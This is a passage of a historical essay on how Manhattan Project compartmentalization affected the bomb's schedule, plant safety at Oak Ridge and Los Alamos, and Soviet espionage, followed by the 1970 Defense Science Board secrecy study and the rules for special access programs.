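Gunn's production figure allows a rough check of his accusation. A 20% increase yields one extra day's worth of uranium every five days, so gaining eight days takes about forty days at the higher rate. Starting S-50 earlier would have gained another six days for each month. In September 1943 a report had called Abelson's process "extraordinarily attractive" and recommended bringing it into the Army's program. If Groves had agreed then, instead of nine months later, the project would have gained about 54 more days.

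Even that estimate is probably too high. The electromagnetic plant was only getting started in early 1944, so it could not have used the enriched material for some of those months. The steam for S-50 also came from the power station of the gaseous diffusion plant, which was still unfinished when Groves made his decision. A delay of several weeks is believable, but a delay of many months would require S-50 to have been far more productive than Gunn himself said it was.

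The Navy also had trouble getting technical information from the Army after a cylinder exploded at the Philadelphia plant in September 1944 and killed two men. Army officials gave assurances about the equipment, but their representative said he had orders not to reveal the supporting calculations. Gunn wrote that he was left to assume the Army's figures were infallible, "an assumption which I am not ready to make".

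### Plants that worked

In February 1944 Szilard gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time. He doubted that the gaseous diffusion plant had more than an even chance. Both worked, which would have happened only about one time in four if his odds had been right and the two plants' chances independent. This suggests he was too pessimistic, though two plants are little evidence.

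Szilard complained that every competent scientist in Chicago had wanted du Pont to build a water-cooled pilot reactor of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts before building the Hanford reactors. Du Pont instead went straight to three units of 250,000 kilowatts each, with only a 1,000-kilowatt air-cooled reactor to learn from. The gamble succeeded. If officials had followed the scientists' unanimous advice, as Szilard thought they should have done more often, they might have lost months on a pilot plant that Hanford turned out not to need.

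The choice of water cooling is evidence for the other side. Through most of 1942 the laboratory's leaders backed a helium-cooled reactor, and Wigner had one engineer helping with his water-cooled design. That September a directive required the scientists to drop cooling systems that could not deliver useful amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. Szilard wrote that water cooling was available to du Pont only because people had disobeyed. When du Pont discovered the problems with helium and abandoned it in February 1943, Wigner's design was ready. Groves valued need-to-know because it kept people to their own tasks, but here the project depended on someone who had kept working on a task his superiors wanted him to drop.

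Abelson's experience fits Groves's view better. He had as much reason as anyone to resent being shut out, but he said in his interview that he knew what he wanted to do and had no time for "a lot of chitchat" with the other plants. Because he had a clear goal and a method that worked, isolation may have saved him time, though it also kept him from finding out what his method was good for.

Szilard thought the largest loss was the inventions that nobody made because the people who might have made them lacked the facts to start from, and he accepted that this loss could not be measured. He suggested finding out by checking whether the Germans had meanwhile produced large amounts of uranium-235 by some far better method. They had not, and at the end of the war they were little nearer to a bomb than at the beginning. Their record gives no sign of a shortcut that the Americans missed, but it doesn't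 rule one out, since Germany never organized a comparable effort.

The project's early forecasts don't show whether compartmentalization delayed the bomb. In 1941 Compton's committee said that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that one might be possible in 1944 if work went quickly. The bomb was ready in 1945, later than Bush hoped but consistent with Compton's limit, and the plants had enough engineering trouble to explain a late finish even if secrecy caused no delay.

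Some scientists who had disliked compartments came to think they had been necessary. James Franck, who had directed chemistry at the Chicago laboratory until he resigned, told a conference in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and that "we have to admit that they had to be". But he also said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time, the National Counterintelligence Center reports. His concession is more persuasive because he had little reason to flatter the Army. He gave no figure for the lost time.

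## How do compartments let errors go unnoticed?

Compartments tend to separate the people who see an error every day from the people who know enough to recognize it, so the error can last a long time. At Oak Ridge, plant workers handled enriched uranium in ways that could have killed them, and neither they nor the Army officers in charge knew it. Open groups also make mistakes, some fatal, but somebody present usually understands the danger.

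### Seeing a fault and recognizing it

In April 1944 Los Alamos received a set of IBM punched-card machines for its calculations. IBM could not send anyone to assemble them because the Army would not say where they were going (Archer 2021, *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*), so three physicists put them together. One of them, Richard Feynman, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he noticed a bent part in a multiplier but left it alone for fear of snapping it. A drafted IBM repairman then spent three days on that machine without finding the trouble, and fixed it at once when Feynman mentioned the bent part.

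Feynman had spotted a bent part but didn't know whether it mattered. The repairman, who would have known what it meant, hadn't seen it. They worked in the same room, so one remark was enough. In separate compartments, neither would have had a reason to make it.

In the imaginary project of sixty people, suppose that ten know how neutrons behave and ten walk past the storage tanks every day. If managers had assigned the knowledge and the job at random, about 1.7 people would have both on average (10 × 10 / 60), and the chance that nobody did would be about 14%. If the physicists are in one compartment and the plant workers in another, nobody has both until managers send a physicist to look at the tanks.

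Compartments make it hard to recognize that someone should go to another site. Manley could send Groves a list of questions about Oak Ridge because he knew what Los Alamos was missing. But a worker who has never heard that water affects neutrons wouldn't know to ask about it, and the physicist who could warn him may not know that the plant uses water.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

At Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, chemists purified the enriched uranium in several stages, in some of which it was dissolved in water.

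Water makes enriched uranium much more dangerous because its hydrogen slows the neutrons from fission. Slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so a chain reaction needs much less uranium in solution than in dry metal. The solution could give off enough radiation to kill people standing nearby, though it would not explode like an atomic bomb.

Most of the staff knew only the false official account of the process, so they could not have worked this out. Even the word "uranium" was forbidden. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* describes how Wilcox, a young chemist at Y-12, had to call the metal "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment. This rule would have made it hard for chemists to ask colleagues about the metal's hazards.

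The Army officers knew a little more, and it misled them. According to Feynman, they had learned roughly how much uranium a bomb required, "20 kilograms or whatever it was", and concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much purified material. But their figure applied to a bomb, which works with fast neutrons. Feynman says that water cuts the amount to less than a tenth, then corrects himself to a hundredth. On those figures, less than two kilograms, or even 200 grams, could have endangered the plant.

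In Feynman's account, the discovery began when Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who led a group at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. Segrè eventually went, and at the plant he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. When he asked if it wouldn't explode, they were astonished. Feynman says the Army first reacted by complaining that letting information in had upset everyone.

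Segrè (1993) gives a different account in *A Mind Always in Motion*. He says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at once with a colleague, Richard Dodson, because nobody had checked whether enough uranium might collect somewhere in the process to start a nuclear reaction. The local chemists had not considered the danger "because of compartmentalization". He and Dodson were under orders not to reveal secrets, but decided that stretching the rules was better than a nuclear disaster. They found several places that were "outright dangerous" and had them corrected.

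Segrè and Feynman both told the story decades later. Segrè is the better witness to his own visit, which Feynman knew about only secondhand. In both versions the warning came from outside the plant, but they differ on how much luck was involved. In Feynman's version, a physicist who had come about something else happened to walk past the right bottle. In Segrè's, Oppenheimer suspected the problem from New Mexico because he knew both what the plant made and how neutrons behaved. The two versions may overlap, since in Feynman's account Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè during the visit, telling him to inspect the entire plant.

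The Y-12 chemists could have learned of the danger from people at Oak Ridge, not only from Los Alamos. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) describes how physicists started a reactor at Oak Ridge on 4 November 1943. Its graphite slowed neutrons, as water does, so the people who ran it understood the effect that the Y-12 chemists had never heard of. Los Alamos even used the effect. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Water Boiler Reactor*, the chemist Gerhart Friedlander recalls that the laboratory used the first batch of enriched uranium from Oak Ridge in a reactor with liquid fuel. Scientists there were deliberately setting up a chain reaction in a uranium solution, while the chemists who supplied the uranium did not know that one was possible.

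### Instructions without reasons

After Segrè's warning, Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely come together. Robert Christy's group did the calculations for material in solution, and Feynman's group did them for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went.

He found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes stacked against the other side of its wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks could act as one. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a tourism article that draws on a biography of Feynman, adds that the plant stored enriched solution in drums holding 300 to 3,000 gallons. The staff could reduce the danger fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the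 solutions and spacing the boxes farther apart.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" without understanding how the process worked. Oppenheimer had also told him he could threaten that Los Alamos would be unable to accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the process. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed to let Feynman explain the physics.

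The boxes on either side of the wall support Feynman's argument. A foreman told only to limit the number of boxes in a room can follow that rule and still create the danger. If he knows why the boxes must stay apart, he has a reason to check the next room. A better rule could mention walls, but its author would have to foresee every such arrangement from another site. Segrè knew the physics and still missed the boxes, so understanding alone is not enough.

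The plant staff then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant that would handle the enriched material. When Feynman came back a few months later, two engineers took him through the blueprints very quickly. He couldn't tell whether a certain symbol stood for a valve or a window and was too embarrassed to ask, so he pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings, found a flaw, and told him he was right.

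Feynman calls this sensational luck, and he may have improved the story over the years. If it happened roughly as he says, he only asked a question, and the engineers already had all the knowledge they needed to find the flaw. They recognized it once they looked because they knew what a buildup of uranium would do, but they had also known this while drawing the plans and still missed it.

At Los Alamos, Segrè's own group had found a much larger error with very little data. The laboratory planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. His group was measuring the spontaneous fission of plutonium, which releases neutrons that could set off the reaction before the pieces came together. By July 1944 the group had only a few counts, but Segrè was sure they were real, and they meant the gun would be too slow for plutonium. The laboratory turned to implosion,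 which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Segrè could see that a few extra counts ruined the plan because he knew what the bomb designers were assuming. Someone whose only task was to report a rate might have waited for better statistics.

### Feynman's computing group

The implosion method depended on long calculations, which ran on IBM machines that Feynman had helped to assemble. The operators, mostly soldiers with technical training, punched numbers into cards and moved the cards from machine to machine. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for.

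Feynman took over the group in early 1945. By his account, it had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain the work to the men. After Feynman gave them a lecture about it, they became excited, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

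The real increase was smaller. Lewis (2021) reports in *Trinity by the Numbers* that the group finished eight implosion problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer counts twelve between April and July 1945. The rate therefore rose a little over threefold, from about 0.9 problems a month to 3. Lewis also reports that the time per problem fell from three months to about three weeks, a speedup of a little over fourfold.

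Even a threefold improvement had several possible causes. In November 1944 the group had started using new machines that could multiply three numbers at once, and some could also divide. To divide on the old machines, operators had to look up a reciprocal in a separate deck of cards and multiply by it. In January 1945 Stanley Frankel, who had helped set up the operation, moved to another group. According to Feynman, Frankel had become so absorbed in making the machines do clever things that he had stopped supervising anyone. The operators also had months of practice by then. Feynman's memoir leaves out Naomi Livesay, who wired the programs, trained the crews and was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines.

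The timing gives Feynman's explanation some support. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his lecture in March 1945, and puts the rate before then at less than one problem a month. If the new machines or Frankel's departure had been enough to raise output, it should have risen before the lecture. But the group finished no problems in March, which was unusually low, and some of the problems it finished that spring may already have been partly done.

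Archer attributes a major part of the speedup to running up to three problems at a time. While one set of cards was at one machine, the other machines had stood idle, so the operators sent through more sets in different colors. Lewis credits the soldiers with this idea and says they had it after the lecture. If so, the idea was one way the lecture helped, not a separate cause of the speedup. But the men could have noticed the idle machines without knowing about the bomb, so the lecture probably gave them a reason to care about the delay rather than the knowledge to remove it.

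Another of their inventions dealt more directly with errors. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had a few weeks to calculate the energy release for the final design. A mistake on one card at first affected only the cards next to it, but it spread further in both directions with each pass through the machines. The usual fix was to go back and repeat the work. Instead, the operators took about ten cards from around the mistake and ran them separately. This small deck went around faster than the full deck of about fifty, so it could catch up and replace the bad cards. If the damage spread by one card in each direction per pass, as Feynman's description suggests, it would cover nine cards after four passes, so the operators had only a few passes before ten cards were too few.

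To use this method, the operators had to understand how each number depended on its neighbors. Feynman says they also knew by then that a higher pressure meant more energy released. Lewis notes that dust from the road often made the machines' relays stick and produce errors. People who know what the pressure means are better placed to notice when such an error produces one that makes no sense.

The laboratory also had about 25 people, mostly women, who calculated by hand, and nobody explained the project's purpose to them. They caught mistakes by doing the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked the work at intermediate points. So people can find arithmetic errors without knowing what the sums are for. But repeating a calculation does not help when the instructions are wrong, because two people who follow them will get the same wrong answer. The Oak Ridge chemists, for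 example, could have followed their procedures perfectly and still filled a tank with too much uranium.

Nobody recorded whether the hand-computing group would have worked faster with the same lecture. The IBM group is good evidence that informed workers found better methods, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the threefold increase came from the lecture.

Secrecy could make checking harder even when informed people did the work. In 1945 a new IBM laboratory at Columbia did some calculations for Los Alamos and mailed back the results without labels, so that they would mean nothing to anyone who intercepted them. Anyone checking the figures for errors would have needed the labels too.

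### Mistakes among people who knew

Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium and let its scientists talk freely, but it still had the kind of accident that Segrè and Feynman had feared at Oak Ridge. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reviews four from 1945 and 1946. In each, an experiment set off a stronger chain reaction than the scientists intended. Two of the accidents killed people, although everyone doing the experiments knew how chain reactions worked.

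On 21 May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was showing a colleague how to bring a plutonium core close to a chain reaction. He lowered a beryllium shell over the core by hand to reflect neutrons back into it. Slotin had been at the start-up of the Oak Ridge reactor and had as much experience of such work as almost anyone. He had offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, working nearby, joked that in that case he would leave, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. Minutes later Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin knocked the shell away and stopped the reaction, but he had received a fatal dose of radiation.

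Schreiber wrote a week later that there had been enough observers "who, by their silence, agreed to the procedure". They could see what Slotin was doing and knew what could go wrong, but they trusted him. An open group can miss an error because nobody wants to object to an expert. Feynman recalls that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked to discuss ideas with him privately before meeting the senior scientists, because Bohr had noticed that Feynman was the only one who would tell him when an idea was crazy.

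The accidents also weaken Feynman's case for understanding over rules, because the Los Alamos experimenters understood their work well but had few rules. Malenfant blames managers for failing to introduce proper controls after the earlier accidents, and thinks familiarity had made people careless. After a researcher working alone received a fatal dose in August 1945, the laboratory forbade solo work on hazardous experiments. That rule put more people in the room with Slotin, but it didn't require any of them to stop him. Malenfant recommends that someone with experience of similar experiments review each plan independently. A secret project can arrange this by giving an outsider security clearance.

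Open Los Alamos had four accidents and the memoirs of wartime Oak Ridge mention none, but comparing these counts is misleading. The Los Alamos scientists were deliberately working close to the point where a chain reaction starts, while the Oak Ridge chemists were not trying to go near it. The Los Alamos scientists could also respond to what went wrong. They banned solo work after one death and stopped all assembly by hand after the next. Before Segrè's visit, nobody at Y-12 could have proposed a rule about storing uranium solutions, because nobody there knew that one was needed.

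The reactor start-up at Oak Ridge shows how knowing what to look for helps people recognize an unexpected event. The physicists had overestimated how much uranium the reactor needed, so it reached a chain reaction during the night, hours before its directors had planned. The physicists recognized the reaction because they were loading the uranium to produce one, and Slotin went to knock on the directors' doors at four in the morning.

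The weapons sites later pooled what they knew in *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956), which was written by staff at four sites, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Sharing this knowledge did not prevent an accident at Y-12 two years later with enriched uranium solution in a drum, the danger Segrè and Feynman had warned about. But the plant's operator, Union Carbide Nuclear Company, had its final report, *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958), ready six weeks after the accident. The company sent it to the government's standard distribution list for unclassified reports, so people at other sites could check their own drums.

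## Do compartments keep secrets?

Compartments probably limited what some wartime spies could hand over, but they did not keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union. The most damaging spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, mostly passed on what his own jobs required him to know. Germany and Japan never got a spy inside the bomb project, though compartments were only one of several reasons.

### What the security officers caught

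The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence officers found about a hundred cases of suspected espionage, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. In early 1944 project leaders reported "suspicious indications" of Axis spying but no actual case. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, concludes that German and Japanese scientists heard only rumors of the project.

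Soviet agents were more successful. In October 1942 a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, to stay in his job and learn about its secret work. Counterintelligence agents noticed the leak in February 1943. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could into posts where officers could watch them. In 1944 another Berkeley scientist told Soviet consular officials about reactors and some of the chemistry before he too lost his job. A Soviet engineer in Chicago had obtained considerable technical information from several employees by the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944. One of the dismissed employees was an Army reserve officer, and security officials later found highly classified material in his baggage in northern Canada.

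Officers caught these people through surveillance and informants' tips, usually after some information had gone. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that officers at Los Alamos read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies. At least four spies worked there. Project officers learned of the spying only after the war, and Fuchs did not confess until 1950. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, became publicly known as a spy in the 1990s. Historians identified the fourth, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, in 2019, though the FBI had known about him since 1955, according to Carr and McGehee (2021) in *The fourth atomic spy*.

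There may have been other sources, so any list of wartime leaks is a minimum. Several Soviet sources are still known only by their code names. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet officers wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

Secrecy also gave the project away in one respect. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce, and he warned Stalin in a letter in April 1942. Soviet intelligence had already heard about the British work from its agents in London.

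### What each spy could reach

Fuchs came to the United States with the British scientific mission, and the Army accepted Britain's assurance that he could be trusted. In 1944 he worked in New York on the gaseous diffusion method of enriching uranium. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says he was one of three Britons with complete access to that work. He then moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he could attend meetings that covered every division.

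Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, calls Fuchs nearly unique among senior researchers because he knew in detail both how to design the bomb and how to produce material for it. Project managers had tried to keep these two kinds of knowledge apart, but Fuchs combined them just by changing jobs. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, notes that Fuchs knew much less about making plutonium.

Hall was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, he worked on experiments for the implosion bomb and measured how much uranium the other bomb needed. He gave his first Soviet contact a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of implosion. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it confirmed what Fuchs had reported. Soviet scientists could more readily trust a surprising design when two people who did not know about each other had described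 it.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had far less access. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944, and the laboratory kept its purpose from him until November, when his wife told him he was working on an atomic bomb. She had heard it from someone outside the laboratory, his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy ring. In January Rosenberg described a type of atomic bomb to Greenglass so that he would know what to look for.

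Greenglass's shop made molds for explosive lenses, charges shaped to focus a blast inward. Scientists brought in rough sketches and explained what they needed, so he learned that much on the job. He picked up the rest from friends elsewhere in the laboratory, by listening closely and asking questions without showing why he was interested. By September 1945 he knew enough to write about twelve pages on the bomb and include a cross-section. His sketches of the lens molds left out the dimensions, but the scientist who had ordered the molds testified that an expert could have told from Greenglass's material what Los Alamos was doing.

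Greenglass's limits showed when a Soviet official asked him for a formula for the lenses and he could not supply it. Harry Gold, the courier who collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, later offered to visit both again, but his superior told him that Greenglass was not worth the trouble.

Compartments may not explain the difference between Greenglass and Fuchs, who worked at the same laboratory under different rules. The Joint Committee attributed Greenglass's failure with the formula to his lack of scientific training, and Fuchs might have worked out the formula from the same sketches. Greenglass also learned much more than the rules allowed, which suggests that they slowed him down rather than stopped him.

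Seborer's case is even weaker evidence. Carr argues that Seborer could have known about the bomb's firing circuits but little else, because need-to-know applied strictly to technicians. No document shows what he took. An official who looked into the case in 1956 confirmed that staff could leave safes open as long as an authorized person was watching. Carr may well be right about Seborer, but he assumes that the compartments worked, so his estimate can't prove that they did.

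### Was Los Alamos too open?

The laboratory's open discussions meant that Fuchs could take more information. Hans Bethe, his superior, said that Fuchs did not work on the hydrogen bomb but "could read any of the documents" about it. Under Groves's rule, he would have had no need to know their contents.

Fuchs helped to develop the implosion bomb, so no compartment that let him do his job could have hidden it from him. He had learned what he knew about gaseous diffusion in New York, before he reached Los Alamos. Stricter compartments at Los Alamos would therefore have protected the hydrogen bomb papers and much of the other divisions' work, but probably not the two things the Soviet Union most wanted from him. They would also have made it harder for people like Segrè to see that a result in one group ruined a plan in another.

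Sites with stricter rules leaked too. Besides the cases at Berkeley and Chicago, an unidentified source gave the Soviet Union information about gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943. Wellerstein warns that focusing on the Los Alamos spies exaggerates that laboratory's importance compared with Oak Ridge's.

Los Alamos seems to have lost so many secrets mainly because volunteers happened to work where the most valuable knowledge was, and its openness then let them take more of it. Soviet targeting, the other common explanation, seems to have mattered less. Moscow did press its officers in the United States for sources inside the project, but the historian John Earl Haynes says in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that they never made contact with any of the people Moscow first named. The officers lost touch with Fuchs early in 1944 and only later discovered that he had gone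 to Los Alamos. Hall found them himself by visiting the Communist Party's office in New York while on vacation.

### People who belong inside

A compartment cannot stop someone on its list from repeating what he learns there. Fuchs was known for scrupulously obeying the security rules, and he had little reason to break them because they already gave him access to the information he wanted. Later leakers such as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were also insiders with authorized access.

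Compartments can still help by limiting how many people know enough to reveal the most important secrets. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian projects, but that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union broad and vital information. It attributed this small number partly to compartments. Most of the other participants also lacked the education to understand the main secrets.

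Suppose that 100 of the 200,000 were willing to spy and that 300 had sweeping access. If willingness were unrelated to access, the expected number of spies among the 300 would be 100 × 300 / 200,000, or 0.15, compared with the four the committee counted. The chance of having none would be about 86%.

The difference is too large to attribute to bad luck. Soviet officers preferred insiders and sought out at least one of the four, Allan Nunn May, because he was both a Communist and an atomic scientist. American Communists were also disproportionately well educated, so they were more likely than most people to get jobs that required access to the secrets. Compartments protect well when disloyalty is spread at random, but much less when an enemy can choose whom to approach or when the project needs the people most likely to sympathize with him. The committee concluded that choosing trustworthy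 people comes first, and that physical barriers and document controls are secondary.

### Leaks that never happened

Nobody can count the secrets that compartments protected, because a leak that does not happen leaves no record. The Manhattan Project also used so many precautions at once that their effects are hard to separate. Its officers investigated employees, isolated whole towns and read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for dangerous items. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers reported a general's remark that the Oak Ridge works was secretly making "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far, but compartments inside the plants would not have helped if a German agent had read it first.

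The same compartments were used against both the Axis and the Soviet Union, with very different results. The American authorities quickly caught most of the spies Germany sent, while the Soviet Union had hundreds of American informants. This suggests that much of the Axis failure was due to weak Axis espionage. Still, compartments may have mattered more against Germany, because there the aim was to hide the project's existence, which any construction worker who knew of it could have revealed. Shapin reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon.

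May's case comes closest to showing an observable benefit. He was a British physicist working in Canada, and by October 1944 he had spent more time at the Chicago laboratory's reactor site than any other British physicist. In spring 1945 Groves refused him another visit, which would have lasted a month. Groves did not suspect him but did not want him to learn so much about the latest work. May was by then passing information to the Soviet Union, so the refusal probably kept a month's worth of reactor research from the Soviets.

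It came late, however. May already knew important facts about the Hanford reactors, and he gave his contact a written report and samples of uranium. Groves also had a motive for telling the story, which he did in a letter after May's arrest. A senator read the letter aloud during what the newspaper report *Knows Too Much* calls a "furious" debate over the Army's role in atomic energy. But a Canadian inquiry supported Groves on the main point, finding that nobody in Canada could have revealed how to make the bomb.

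The Soviet spies at Los Alamos are better evidence that compartments work. Soviet intelligence kept its agents apart, so Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked there at the same time without knowing about each other. But Fuchs and Greenglass shared a courier, Gold. When Fuchs confessed, his description led the FBI to Gold, who led it to Greenglass, who led it to the Rosenbergs. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not incriminate him. The FBI suspected Hall because of decoded Soviet messages, but the government would not reveal in court that it could read them, and he was never charged. He also refused to admit anything when questioned, which may have saved him as much as the separate courier did.

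### How long a technical secret lasts

Even a well-kept secret loses its value once a rival discovers the same thing. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Department of Defense, considered how long the Pentagon could expect its technical secrets to last. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had organized the colloquium at Los Alamos.

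The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised officials not to rely on more than one year for anything vital. Spies might steal the information, or competent scientists elsewhere might work it out. Britain and China had both built hydrogen bombs without long delays, despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions. The task force added that nobody had ever kept secret a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work.

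These figures are the judgment of experienced people. The task force did not track a sample of secrets to see when each one got out, which would be difficult because governments rarely announce what they have stolen. Its one-year figure fits the implosion bomb. The laboratory decided in the summer of 1944 to concentrate on implosion, and Fuchs and Hall passed on the main ideas within about a year.

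Information often stays classified long after it has stopped being secret. At the Rosenbergs' trial in 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified Greenglass's information about the lenses so that the jury could hear it. The commission planned to classify it again afterward, although the Soviet Union had already had it for about six years. The task force suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

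A secret that has leaked can still be worth guarding. Congress's Joint Committee had read Fuchs's confession and explained why it had not been published in full. The committee said that Fuchs might have forgotten to pass something on, or a courier might have garbled it, and publication would have let Soviet scientists fill the gaps. This argument is sound for exact figures but weaker for a general principle, which is hard to garble.

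The task force thought that officials paid too little attention to how secrecy harmed American research. It said that classification could easily do "far more harm than good" by stifling criticism and review. It also heard that secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. Its examples of what openness could achieve were microwave electronics and computing, where the American lead grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and civilian reactors, which advanced quickly after declassification in the mid-1950s. These fields also had a great deal of money and other reasons to grow, so the examples show that openness was compatible with fast progress but not how much of the progress it caused.

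Its main recommendations were:

- Officials should leave most research and early development unclassified, and concentrate on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques.
- Anyone who classifies something should justify it in writing and set an expiry date, generally one to five years away. Much Top Secret technical information then took twelve years to become public.
- Officials should weigh what a rival would lose through secrecy against what American developers would lose.

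The task force thought that these changes could reduce classified technical information by as much as 90%, and that officials would guard the rest more carefully. It wanted strict need-to-know rules for high-level military plans, because publishing them would not speed up anyone's research. Some members favored complete openness, but the group agreed that the country would not accept it.

### What a short lead is worth

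A secret that lasts only a year may still be worth keeping. Suppose one country needs three years to build a weapon, and its rival needs four years from the time it learns of the idea. If the first country works openly, the rival starts at the same time and finishes one year behind. Hiding the idea for a year would extend that lead to two years.

But secrecy may also slow the country that uses it. If it delays the first country by six months, the lead is eighteen months, which is still longer than the one-year lead it would have had working in the open. If it delays the first country by more than a year, working in the open would have been better. In this simple case, secrecy lengthens the lead only when it delays the rival more than it delays the first country. This calculation ignores the fact that a rival could also learn from the first country's later results if they were public, which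 would make secrecy more valuable.

The task force's advice roughly follows from the differences between early research and development. Secrecy slows early research a great deal because that work depends on criticism and unexpected connections. Engineers drawing blueprints already know what they are trying to build and whom they need to consult, and a rival who gets their drawings can save a lot of time. The task force accepted that secrecy was most valuable for keeping a lead during development, but called such a lead "transitory" unless another advance followed.

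Compartments may have delayed the American atomic bomb by about as long as perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet one. The Energy Department history estimates that spying brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the Joint Committee also put the gain at 18 months or more. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the four-year American monopoly by that much. Szilard told Congress that compartments had delayed the project by 18 months, though the true figure was probably well under that. During the war, however, Groves's aim was to get a bomb before Germany did, not to lengthen a monopoly. Every month of delay worked against that aim, and secrecy could make up for it only if a leak would have helped Germany or spoiled the surprise.

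After the Soviet test in August 1949, American officials could no longer hope to keep the bomb to themselves, so they used secrecy to stay ahead. Staying ahead takes a steady supply of new ideas, and the task force doubted that tight compartments would produce them. It noted that most of the best scientists worked full time on secret projects during the Second World War, so even a small compartment could draw on varied talent. By 1970 many of them had only a loose connection with military research. The task force concluded that "special access" limits were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs. It had examined only one such program, Eighth Card, and thought the limits should never have applied to it.

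## How do special access programs work, and what is their record?

Special access programs (SAPs) have worked best when everyone with the needed knowledge works inside the same program. Lockheed developed the F-117 stealth aircraft this way, and the Air Force kept it officially secret for ten years. The Navy's A-12, a later stealth aircraft, never flew. Its builders said the government had withheld knowledge gained from other secret aircraft, and no court ever decided whether they were right.

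### From an unofficial label to a formal category

The War Zone traces special access programs to 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower abolished the "restricted" classification. Agencies had used that label to keep information from people who had clearances but did not need it. Some Pentagon offices replaced it with unauthorized "special access" markings. President Richard Nixon gave the programs a legal basis in 1972, and a year later a congressional report found agencies using dozens of such unauthorized labels.

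Until the 1980s, the Pentagon used special access programs almost entirely to protect the development and purchase of weapons. It later extended them to intelligence work and military operations, but its training center says 75 to 80% of the programs cover development and purchasing. Most of the people these programs separate therefore work on engineering problems.

### How officials create a program

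Under the 2009 order, only six senior officials and their principal deputies may create a SAP. Unless a law requires the program, the official must find that specific information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal access rules for its classification level would not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies the same tests to military programs.

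The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the steps for placing information in a special access program (SAP). An office that wants to protect a new technology first asks the Pentagon's central SAP office to open a temporary project. Within 45 days it must submit a plan describing the information, why ordinary security is not enough, and what would have to change for the protection to end. A working group then decides whether the information belongs in an existing program, needs a new one or does not qualify. If nobody has decided after 210 days, the project ends automatically unless it has a waiver. A new umbrella, the broadest kind of program, also requires 30 days' written notice to Congress.

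The plan does not have to include an estimate of how much the restriction would slow the research. The 1970 task force wanted officials to weigh that delay against the harm to a rival, but under the current tests officials consider only whether the information needs protection.

The rules do discourage unnecessary boundaries in other ways. Officials must group similar information in one program where they can, keep programs from overlapping, and review every program each year. They are supposed to create new umbrellas or compartments only rarely.

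### Three degrees of secrecy

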